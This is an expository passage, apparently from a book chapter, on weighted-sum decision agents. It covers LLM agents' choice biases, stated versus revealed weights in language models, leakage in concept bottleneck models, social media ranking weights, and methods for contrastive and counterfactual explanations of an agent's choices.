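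In a second study, Boresta and colleagues asked for choices instead of ratings. Agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between two ways of running a minor injuries unit in an emergency department. One option in each pair had shorter waits, and the other needed fewer opening hours. With Qwen3.5-9B, the agents chose the first option 86% to 90% of the time. A formula that used the waits and hours as well as the order of the options predicted their choices no more accurately than always guessing the first. In separate tests where one option was better on both measures, the agents picked the worse one 6 times out of 30, always when the better one came second.

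The larger Qwen3.5-27B passed all of these separate tests, but it picked the first option in 69% to 82% of its ordinary choices. An agent that ignored the order would pick it about half the time. The waits and hours clearly helped to predict the choices for only two of the six combinations of model and role. A fitting program returns a weight even without such evidence. For the patient played by Qwen3.5-9B, it gave waiting time a weight of 0.70, with a plausible range from 0 to 1.

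To see whether this uncertainty affects decisions, Boresta and colleagues compared choosing by average weights with a more cautious rule. The cautious rule takes a range of plausible weights, finds each option's worst total within that range, and picks the option whose worst total is best. The two rules picked different appointment schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons and different plans for the minor injuries unit in 5 of 6. In one case, average weights led to a schedule with 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime, while the cautious rule picked one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. Sometimes the change hardly mattered, as when a cautious plan was only 0.2% worse, judged by the average weights, than the plan those weights had picked. No patients or staff took part, so the study doesn't show which rule comes closer to what they want.

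### Who does the adding

In the clinic study, an optimisation program used the agents' weights to select the schedule, so the weights determined the result. Han and colleagues' prompts leave the last step to the language model. In the team with fixed roles, the last agent receives the weights and is asked to identify the best alternative, but is not told to add anything up. The transcript can contain a full set of criteria and weights, yet end with an answer that did not come from them.

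*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents that pick an item from a long list according to a person's written wishes. In LISTEN-U, the language model reads the wishes and supplies weights. Code scales every numerical attribute from 0 to 1, computes each item's weighted sum and finds the winner. The model then sees the winner's full description and revises the weights, and the code searches again. LISTEN-T uses no weights. The model picks a favourite from each of several random batches of items, then a winner from the favourites.

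Jovine and colleagues tested LISTEN-U and LISTEN-T on flights, headphones and a set of 4,938 possible university exam timetables, and compared the results with rankings by a person who knew the task well. LISTEN-U, the more legible design, did best when a weighted sum could reproduce the person's ranking and less well when it couldn't. LISTEN-T was more dependable across all the tasks.

Anyone with LISTEN-U's final weights can reproduce its choice exactly, but the weights may reflect factors other than the ones they are named for. The model receives the brand and text description of the leading headphones, but the sum includes neither. If the brand doesn't suit the person's wishes, the model can respond only by changing the weights on other factors, such as price or battery life.

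When a model writes out a weighted sum, a reader can redo the arithmetic. If the footpath's total is 10.9 and waiting's is 10.3, but the model answers "wait", the sum did not determine its choice. A matching answer is weaker evidence that the sum did, because the model may have chosen the footpath first and then produced numbers to fit. A designer who wants the choice to depend on the weights should have the model supply only the numbers, and use a few lines of code to compute the totals and select the highest.

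### Stated and revealed weights

A *stated weight* is one that an agent or its documentation reports. A *revealed weight* is one that a researcher estimates from the agent's choices, as with the couriers' weights earlier. When code computes the sum from the stated weights, the two agree except for estimation error. They may differ when a language model chooses directly and someone then asks it for its weights.

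Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured the difference in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained both models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. They drew each character's five weights at random, from −100 to 100. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights, and common sense would not reveal them, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

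After this training, Plunkett and colleagues had the models make new choices and estimated the revealed weights from those choices. They used separate conversations to ask the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so that the models could not look back at their choices. The table shows the correlations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and revealed weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
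| Stated and revealed weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the revealed ones. To train the models to report their weights, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The last two rows give results for a transfer test on 100 new characters. The models had never seen these characters' choices, so they relied on their own assumptions about what each character would want. Their reports about the choices they made for these characters also improved, which suggests that they had learned more than the answers they were shown.

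These results do not show that the models inspect their own workings. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on choices may also have taught the models to give a matching description, without any "looking inward".

People don't know their own weights perfectly either. Plunkett and colleagues cite papers that found people's self-reports inaccurate, including one by Nisbett and Wilson from 1977, and newer experiments that found them fairly accurate. The highest correlation they know of between people's stated and true weights is about 0.80, from a 2025 study by Morris and others. The trained models came close to that, but it is the best result for people, not a typical one.

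### Newer models

Researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models, whose internal workings they can examine. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it could report its weights. Early in training, the weights revealed by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it stated. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their stated weights ended up negatively correlated with the revealed ones.

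Gemma-4, another open model, gave accurate reports only in its larger version, and only with some training settings. A good result for one model therefore may not hold for a smaller version, or even for the same model after different training.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the network between models that report accurately and models that don't. When they trained only the early layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which process text first, its reports improved markedly. In the 32-billion-parameter model, they measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same trained parts of the network. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of use, accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08. The two groups overlap, so researchers can't yet use this measure to decide whether to trust a particular model.

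In all these experiments except the transfer test, researchers had trained the preferences into the models. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied the choices models make without such training. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B on pairs of drugs, policies or software tools. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. The models chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

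A weighted sum fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the models behaved roughly as if they were adding up weighted attributes. The attribute a model named made the largest contribution to the fitted sum only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches were near ties. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the named attribute differed from the one with the largest contribution 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

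To test whether the named or the fitted attribute was the better guide to a model's choice, Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases in which the two differed and removed the information about one or the other. Removing the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The fitted sum was thus usually more informative than the model's own account, although the named attributes often mattered too.

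Stated and revealed weights can also differ because of how researchers measure the attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in a language model's answers with how they rated actual answers. How well the two matched depended on how researchers measured those qualities. Most measures computed from the text corresponded only weakly to the qualities people perceived. For example, someone who says clarity matters most may reward clear answers every time and still seem inconsistent if the researcher measures clarity by sentence length.

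## Checking that the factors measure what their names say

If a programmer swapped the headings "safety" and "battery" in the delivery robot's table and left the numbers alone, the robot would make the same choices, because the sum uses only the numbers. The headings are there for people, so someone has to check that each number measures what its heading describes. How they check depends on where the number comes from.

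Some factors come from an instrument. For example, the battery score might come from a meter that records the current drawn by the wheels. If the meter leaves out the heater that keeps the parcel warm, the score will understate how much battery the robot uses while waiting in winter, even if the meter is accurate. Other factors come from a rule, such as counting a near miss whenever the robot brakes hard. If the robot often fails to notice cyclists on a street, it will rarely brake for them, and the street will get an excellent safety score.

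A neural network may also predict a factor's score, for example from a camera image. The network learns whatever patterns go with the labels in its training data. If most of the dangerous streets in that data were photographed at night, it may lower the safety score of any dark picture. An engineer can spot a mismatch between a factor's name and what it measures by reading the meter's wiring diagram or the braking rule, but a trained network has no such document, so people have to run experiments to find the mismatch.

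### Concept bottlenecks and how they leak

*Concept bottlenecks* are the most studied designs of this kind. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network scores an input, such as an X-ray, on named concepts, such as "bone spurs". A second part computes the answer, such as how severe the arthritis is, from those scores alone. If the second part is a weighted sum, the concepts are its factors.

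There are three usual ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns from their true values. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

The scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, not a plain yes or no, and this leaves room for *leakage*: information other than the named concept, carried in the number that bears the concept's name. Suppose the delivery company trains a network jointly to rate streets. Wet streets and dark streets are both worse, but "wet" is the only concept with a name. The network could learn these scores:

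| Street | "Wet" score | Contribution (weight −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and light | 0.1 | −1 |
| Dry and dark | 0.3 | −3 |
| Wet and light | 0.7 | −7 |
| Wet and dark | 0.9 | −9 |

If anything above 0.5 counts as wet, the network classifies all four streets correctly, yet darkness still takes 2 points off the total through the factor named "wet". Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A manager who knows that the wet, light street is wet might change its score from 0.7 to 1. Its contribution would then drop to −10, lower than that of the wet, dark street, although the network had already classified it as wet.

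### Experiments on leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by grading arthritis in X-rays using only one of ten medical concepts at a time. A model that received the concept's true value had an average error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the concept from the X-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, though they should have done no better than the model given the true value. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so a single number carried nearly as much useful information as ten.

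Independently trained models did about as well as the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that only independent training might work as intended. But it doesn't ensure that a network uses the right part of an image. In bird photographs, maps of which pixels affected the "wing pattern" score covered the whole bird under both joint and independent training, though Margeloiu and colleagues caution that such maps may not suit these models.

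Sequential training can leak too, even though g is not trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", using a collection that contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore always false and could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network still told them apart from the two scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores of 0.02 and 0.04 both mean "not a 4", but the difference between them depends on the digit's shape, which is a clue to which digit it is.

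Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. In their test, the answer was yes if at least two of three unrelated yes-or-no facts were true. Someone who knows only two of the facts will be right 75% of the time, because the two facts agree half the time, which settles the answer, and the rest of the time the person has to guess. A jointly trained model with named concepts for only two of the facts was right more than 90% of the time. Adding an unnamed slot for the third fact did not solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably pick up that fact and sometimes carried information about the two named ones.

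Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the extra information in the decimals, but it also removes uncertainty that the agent needs. A robot should treat a 55% chance of black ice differently from a 95% chance. Rounding also doesn't make a concept meaningful. When Mahinpei and colleagues made up 100 random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts, the yes-or-no answers were enough to tell odd digits from even with 78% accuracy, and the unrounded scores raised this to 92%. A factor may therefore be useful for reasons that have little to do with its name.

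### Measuring and reducing leakage

High accuracy on the concepts does not rule out leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that got nearly every concept and every answer right on a set of simple images. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy stayed the same, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points because it had relied on information in its scores other than the concepts.

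To measure this, they compare how much the predicted score and the true concept each reveal about the answer:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ is the true value and y is the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If knowing the true value removes 30% of the uncertainty about the answer and knowing the predicted score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.2. A similar measure for pairs of concepts shows whether the score for one carries information about the other.

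Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model when they removed some of the concepts, and in 7 of 9 kinds when they used a weighted sum for a task that a weighted sum can't represent. In the soup example, a fast delivery is worth nothing if the soup has spilled. A network trained to feed a plain sum could learn to output a low speed whenever it detects a spill. The totals would then be about right, but the factor named "speed" would no longer measure speed.

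Before training the whole system, designers can try predicting the answer from the true concepts. If a weighted sum fails and a more flexible model succeeds, a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine the concepts. If even flexible models fail, the list of concepts is incomplete. Emphasizing the concepts more in training reduced leakage, but usually couldn't make up for either problem.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the ECBM design scored 0.002, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Code that computes a weighted sum from the factor scores alone avoids this problem, but the scores can still leak.

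Changing what the network learns can reduce leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a part that predicts each concept's internal representation from the concept's true value. Training can then discourage anything in the representation that the concept doesn't explain. In the street example, this would push the two wet streets towards the same score.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

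*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should not try to remove all leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. When recognising 200 bird species from only 22 named concepts, a leak-free model was right 47.6% of the time. A model that also used 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

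To encourage the larger model to keep using the named concepts, the training penalised it for wrong answers given after the true values of all 22 concepts had replaced its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga found that the two models shared, on average, 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species. Two leak-free models from separate training runs shared 4.5. But this comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights. A designer who adopts the method for a weighted-sum agent could show the unnamed contributions on a separate line, so that a reader can see how much of each total is unexplained.

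Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that people rarely correct every concept. They tested bird models with 50 named concepts by correcting them one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's kind of training, 91.2% of these sequences at some point gave worse predictions than making no corrections. The model had learned to combine its imperfect scores with the unnamed numbers, and correcting one score disrupted that combination.

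Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse. The share of harmful sequences fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst setback fell by 93%, with almost no change in accuracy. The setbacks had been small to begin with. Still, correcting one factor in such a model may not improve the decision, even if the correction is right.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

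When factors measure what their names say, the names can help people find faults in an agent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that play Atari games using named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects. These agents choose actions with a decision tree rather than a weighted sum. In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues read the Pong agent's tree, they found that the agent compared its paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

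The agent had been winning by relying on the opponent's paddle, which worked because the game moves that paddle to follow the ball. The heights of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing, their agent did no better than random play, and neither did ordinary neural networks trained on the same game. Maps of what influenced the ordinary networks had looked sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

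The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent, which then played well whether or not the opponent was visible. A person could find and fix the fault because the objects' positions were read almost without error from the game's memory. If a network had estimated the ball's position partly from the opponent's paddle, the tree would still have shown the word "ball", and nobody would have had a reason to look further.

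### What ranking weights reveal

Social media companies use weighted sums to decide which posts people see. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions", a score based on likes, emoji reactions, comments and reshares. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported from internal documents in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that since 2017 Facebook had counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a like, so an angry face earned a post as many points as a heart.

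The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an early warning from Facebook staff that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), company researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more outraged and sensational because such posts did well, and that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder. An accurate count of reactions could still be a poor measure of meaningful interaction, and it became a worse one as people learned how to raise it.

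The Cato Institute objects that people used the "love" reaction 25 to 30 times as often as the angry one, so love did far more to promote posts, and that Facebook later cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. Love did add more points in total, but a post that made people angry still earned five times as many points from each angry reaction as from a like. To work out how much a factor affects a ranking, people need to know its weight and also how often, and on which posts, its score is high.

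Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. A neural network predicted how likely a user was to take various actions on a post. The program multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a revised set of weights from that year, including the first three below. The fourth comes from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and the last from Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

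| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author responds to | 75 |
| Report | about −369 |

If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 13.5, a post about a new bridge that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. A provocative post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.425 and ranks higher. Even if the predictions are accurate, the reply factor counts an insult the same as a thoughtful answer.

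Outsiders could learn from the release which actions counted and how Twitter weighed them against each other at the time, but they could not reproduce anyone's feed. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that the data and the trained model's parameters were missing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that the data matter much more than the code, because they contain the patterns of behaviour that the network learns. The main code also had only zeros as placeholders for the weights, and *Engagement Weight Calculator* points out that the company could change the real values without releasing new code.

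Computer scientists at Cornell and Berkeley found that the algorithm amplified tweets expressing strong emotions, especially anger, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*. No weight in the table refers to anger. The researchers had to study the tweets that the algorithm promoted, and a list of weights can't replace that.

In May 2026 X published a newer version. Its documentation says that the company has removed every hand-engineered feature, so a single large network now makes the predictions. The last step is still a weighted sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the program multiplies each of about sixty predictions, such as the chance of a reply or a block, by its own weight and adds up the results. A reader can see what the company rewards, but not why the network predicts that a particular user will reply.

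### Tests that a designer can run

Designers have an advantage over outsiders because they can feed the system any input. The table shows four tests applied to a safety score that a network predicts from the delivery robot's camera.

| Test | Example | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the named thing | Add fast traffic to a simulated street | The score hardly moves |
| Change everything else | Show the same street with a brighter picture or a different shopfront | The score moves |
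| Use unfamiliar conditions | Try a town that is not in the training data | The score stops matching the real danger |
| Compare with an independent measurement | Have people watch the street and count near misses | The two disagree |

A designer needs both of the first two tests, because a score that reacts to everything would pass the first and a score stuck at 0.9 would pass the second. Records of past trips can't replace these tests when two things nearly always occur together. No amount of data from ordinary games of Pong would have clearly separated the effect of the ball from that of the opponent's paddle, so Delfosse and colleagues had to hide one of them.

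A designer can use the weights to work out how much unwanted movement in a factor's score is too much. In the original example, the footpath beats waiting by 0.6 points and safety has a weight of 8. If a bright shopfront lowers the footpath's safety score by more than 0.6 / 8 = 0.075, the robot will wait instead. The designer can set the tolerance by doing the same calculation for the closest decisions the robot is likely to face.

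Simulators make independent comparisons easier because they hold the true values. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested learning agents for leakage by replacing their concept estimates with the true values from the environment. If an agent does much worse with the true values, its estimates were carrying information other than the concepts they are named for. Doing well doesn't rule out leakage, since Parisini and colleagues found that some designs trained with such replacements pass this test despite heavy leakage.

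Another warning sign is a system that does better than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. By this measure, the digit model that was never shown a four or a five had 19 percentage points of leakage. The measure doesn't apply to models that are openly allowed to use other information, and it can miss leakage in a model whose other mistakes cancel the gain.

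When a factor fails a test, the designer can retrain the network, remove the factor or give it a more accurate name. If the safety score depends only on how many people are in view, "few pedestrians" is a better name, and the designer can then decide whether a weight of 8 is appropriate. The tests need repeating whenever someone retrains the network, even on the same data. In one of Mahinpei and colleagues' examples, the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy and the predicted scores gave 95.9%. Changing only the function that produced the scores lowered their accuracy to 89.5%, so scores with the same names now contained a different amount of extra information.

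## Explaining a single choice from the numbers

Suppose the delivery robot's factors pass these tests, and someone asks why it took the footpath. A person who expected it to use the road needs a different answer from a person who expected it to wait. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question why an agent took this action and not a particular other one. For a weighted-sum agent it takes only subtraction. Factor i separates action a from action b by

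Δᵢ(a, b) = wᵢ × (fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(b))

and these differences add up to a's lead over b.

| Comparison | Speed | Safety | Battery | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath against road | 2.5 − 4.5 = −2.0 | 7.2 − 3.2 = +4.0 | 1.2 − 1.0 = +0.2 | 2.2 |
| Footpath against waiting | 2.5 − 0.5 = +2.0 | 7.2 − 8.0 = −0.8 | 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent chose the footpath over the road because the footpath is safer, although it is slower. It chose the footpath over waiting because the footpath is faster, although it is less safe. An explanation therefore has to name the alternative, since "because it is safer" is a good answer to someone who asks why the agent didn't take the road, but a false one to someone who asks why it didn't wait.

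### The fewest reasons that settle the choice

Three differences are easy to read, but an agent with a dozen factors produces a dozen. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to what they call a *minimal sufficient explanation*:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, ignoring their signs. Call the sum d.
2. List its advantages from the largest down, and stop as soon as their sum is greater than d.
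3. Leave out the smallest advantage on that list and call the sum of the others v. List the disadvantages from the largest down until their sum is greater than v.

Step 2 gives the shortest possible list because no two advantages add up to more than the two largest, and the same goes for three or four. Step 3 shows why the list can't be any shorter.

In the comparison with the road, d is 2.0, and the safety advantage of 4.0 is enough to outweigh it. In the comparison with waiting, d is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the speed advantage of 2.0 is enough. Each explanation lists only one advantage, so v is 0 and only the largest disadvantage needs to be added. The explanations are "safer, though slower" for the road and "faster, though less safe" for waiting, and neither mentions battery.

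The saving is larger with more factors. Suppose a later version of the robot has six and chooses a canal path over the high street.

| Factor | Canal path minus high street | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +2.4 | Yes |
| Smooth ride | +1.5 | Yes |
| Quietness | +0.4 | No |
| Speed | −2.6 | Yes |
| Battery | −0.3 | No |
| Radio signal | −0.1 | No |

The canal path's disadvantages add up to 3.0, and its advantages in safety and smoothness add up to 3.9. Safety accounts for only 2.4 of that, which is less than the loss of speed alone. So the robot can report that the canal path is safer and smoother, that these advantages together outweigh all the disadvantages, and that safety by itself would not have made up for the slower trip.

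When the chosen action is at least as good on every factor, both lists are empty, and the program should report this instead of printing nothing. The method can't shorten the explanation of a decision that depends on every factor. If two advantages are exactly equal and only one is needed, Juozapaitis and colleagues break the tie by lexicographic order, so whether the user sees a factor can depend on its name.

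*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the method and reports how many reasons it needs to explain a choice. Their agent collected fruit on a grid while lightning struck at random, and its forecasts had nine parts, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one situation, the disadvantages of moving right instead of up came to 0.20, and the three largest advantages came to 0.22, enough to outweigh the disadvantages. In the vast majority of comparisons, though, a single advantage was enough. The task may partly explain this, since each fruit lies in one place and a move often brings the agent closer to one fruit in particular.

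Comparing two actions at a time also keeps explanations short. Erwig and colleagues contrast their method with Khan, Poupart and Black's 2009 method, which has to show that the chosen action beats all the others at once. According to Juozapaitis and colleagues, the older method also assigns the worst possible value to any reason it leaves out. For the delivery robot, safety and speed give the footpath 7.2 + 2.5 = 9.7 points. If battery counted as 0, the footpath would not beat the 10.3 points for waiting, so the older method would have to include all three factors.

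Engineers can use the full list of differences to find faults. One of Juozapaitis and colleagues' simulated spacecraft kept crashing when it could have fired an engine. The differences showed that it chose to do nothing because it forecast that this would avoid penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. The same agent also forecast large positive totals for factors that could only reduce its score, and the researchers traced this to the program that adjusted the network during training. The differences were calculated correctly but from wrong forecasts, which can happen with any agent that learns its forecasts.

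### What would have changed the choice

A person may also want to know what would have made the robot do something else. If the other weights stay fixed, actions a and b tie when the weight of factor i reaches

wᵢ − lead / (fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(b))

For speed, this gives the two limits mentioned earlier. The robot waits if the weight is below 5 − 0.6 / 0.4 = 3.5 and takes the road if it is above 5 − 2.2 / (−0.4) = 10.5. For battery, the robot takes the footpath at any weight from 0 up to 4.

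Each range holds only if the other weights stay the same. Changing the speed weight to 4 doesn't alter the choice, and neither does changing the battery weight to 3. But if the designer makes both changes, waiting scores higher, 11.1 to 11.0. An interface that shows the ranges side by side should warn people about this.

Dividing the lead by a factor's weight gives the change in that factor's score that would produce a tie. The footpath's speed score could fall by 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, from 0.5 to 0.38, before the robot preferred to wait. The road's safety score would have to rise by 2.2 / 8 = 0.275, to 0.675, for the road to tie with the footpath. Sometimes the required score is outside the scale. Waiting would need a battery score of 1.2 to tie, but the maximum is 1.

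Saulières defines a *counterfactual explanation* as one that identifies which part of the input would have to change for the output to change, and notes that research on reinforcement learning has produced relatively few of them. Finding the smallest such change usually takes a search through possible inputs in a neural network, but in a weighted sum it takes one division for each combination of factor and alternative action.

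The result still needs translating, because few people know what a speed score of 0.38 means. If a score of 1 stands for 10 kilometres an hour, the delivery robot can report that it would have waited if crowds had slowed it to less than 3.8 kilometres an hour. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, describes a simulated warehouse robot that records conditions of this kind. It stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away and logged that it would have slowed down instead at 2 metres or more, and carried on if the risk of collision had been below 0.2. But the robot calculates that risk from the distance, so changing one would change the other. The delivery robot has the same problem, because fewer people on the footpath would make it both faster and safer. A what-if answer that changes only its speed may therefore describe conditions that could not occur.

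### Wording and order

Programmers were working on ways to explain weighted sums long before anyone applied such explanations to learning agents. In *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987) began by asking twelve computer operators at an IBM research centre how they would deal with a large print job when its printer had broken down. One operator said "cost!" when asked why waiting for the repair was better than installing a new printer, and said that tape was quick when asked why copying the job to tape was better than waiting. The operators named whatever differed between the two options, which is also what subtracting one option's weighted factors from the other's shows.

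Klein's proposed program, UTIL, selected reasons largest first, as Juozapaitis and colleagues did three decades later. In one example, it recommended storing a print job on disk rather than printing it on expensive paper. The disk scored 0.12 higher on material cost and 0.08 higher on how fast it cleared the queue, but 0.15 lower on how soon the user got the output. The cost advantage alone did not outweigh the 0.15 disadvantage, so the program gave both advantages as reasons. Klein considered any further advantages unnecessary to justify the choice.

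The program had two commands for asking about a choice. WHY compared the winner with its two closest rivals, a sensible default when the user hasn't named an alternative. But it listed only advantages, so in the disk example it left out the largest difference, the delay to the user. WHY NOT compared the winner with an option the user named. It also included the main disadvantage, as an explanation meant for someone checking a robot always should.

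UTIL also turned score differences into words, such as "slightly" for 0.2 and "much" for 0.9. It chose these words before multiplying by the weights, which can give the wrong emphasis. The footpath scores 0.3 lower than waiting on battery and only 0.1 lower on safety, so battery would sound like the bigger drawback, though the footpath loses more points on safety (0.8 against 0.6). Klein also had the program add a concrete fact to a reason, such as the $100 worth of paper that the expensive option would use. If the robot's reason is "safer, because it keeps away from lorries", the listener can check it.

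The order of reasons affects how people take them. Carenini and Moore's *A Strategy for Generating Evaluative Arguments* applies textbook advice on argument to a program that recommends houses. The program puts the strongest reason first and the second strongest last. Among the objections, it puts the strong ones in the middle and the weak ones at either end, to reduce their effect. This order is meant to persuade a buyer, but an accident investigator would be better served by a plain list in order of size, with the objections as easy to find as the advantages.

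Carenini and Moore also describe a different way to shorten the list, which they adapted from a book that Klein published in 1994. The program mentions a factor only if its difference is greater than

mean + k × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the factors being compared, and the designer picks k. Applied to the sizes of the six differences in the canal example, k = 0 keeps speed, safety and smoothness, the same three as before. With k = 1, only speed and safety remain. The listener then hears that the canal path is 2.4 points better on safety and 2.6 points worse on speed, which is an argument for the high street. A minimal sufficient explanation can't fail in this way, because its advantages always outweigh all the disadvantages.

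Some evidence suggests that shorter arguments are more persuasive. Carenini and Moore, in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Argument Conciseness on Argument Effectiveness*, had 30 people pick their four favourite houses from a collection, then showed them a new house chosen to suit their preferences. Ten people got an argument for it that used about 10 of the 19 available facts, ten got one that used about 16, and ten got no argument. People who read the shorter argument liked the new house significantly more, relative to their other picks, than either of the other groups did. Those who got no argument spent longer exploring the houses. The experiment measured how much people liked the house, though, and a persuasive explanation may not help them understand the choice.

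The same research programme found weaker support for the claim that tailoring an argument to a person's preferences makes it more effective. Carenini and Moore (2006), in *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments*, report that their experiment only marginally confirmed this, though they add that other researchers had since found further support. A robot's explanation has less room for tailoring, because it has to use the weights that determined the decision, even if the listener would have chosen different ones.

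### Easy and close decisions

Labreuche (2011) objected in *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model* that earlier work had no formal justification for which arguments it selected. Labreuche also argued that obvious decisions and close ones need different kinds of reasoning. The robot's choices fit this well, since the order of its weights is enough to explain why it chose the footpath over the road, but not why it chose the footpath over waiting.

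For close decisions, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) break the comparison into a sequence of swaps. The robot could explain its choice over waiting in two steps:

| Step | Speed | Safety | Battery | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from waiting | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | – |
| Give up some safety for speed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2 |
| Give up some battery for speed, which gives the footpath | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +1.0 − 0.6 = +0.4 |

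A listener who accepts both trades has to accept the footpath, and one who disagrees can reject a particular trade without doing any arithmetic. The drawback is that an explanation can be long. Belahcene and colleagues proved that there is no general limit on how many trades it may need, although there is a limit when each factor has only two levels.

If the agent doesn't use a plain sum, subtraction no longer gives each factor a separate share. In *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, Labreuche and Fossier propose an index of each factor's influence that works for any model with a tree of criteria. It extends the Shapley value, which averages the effect of changing a factor over every order in which the factors could change. For a plain sum the order makes no difference, so a factor's Shapley value is the difference in its contribution.

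### When correct arithmetic misleads

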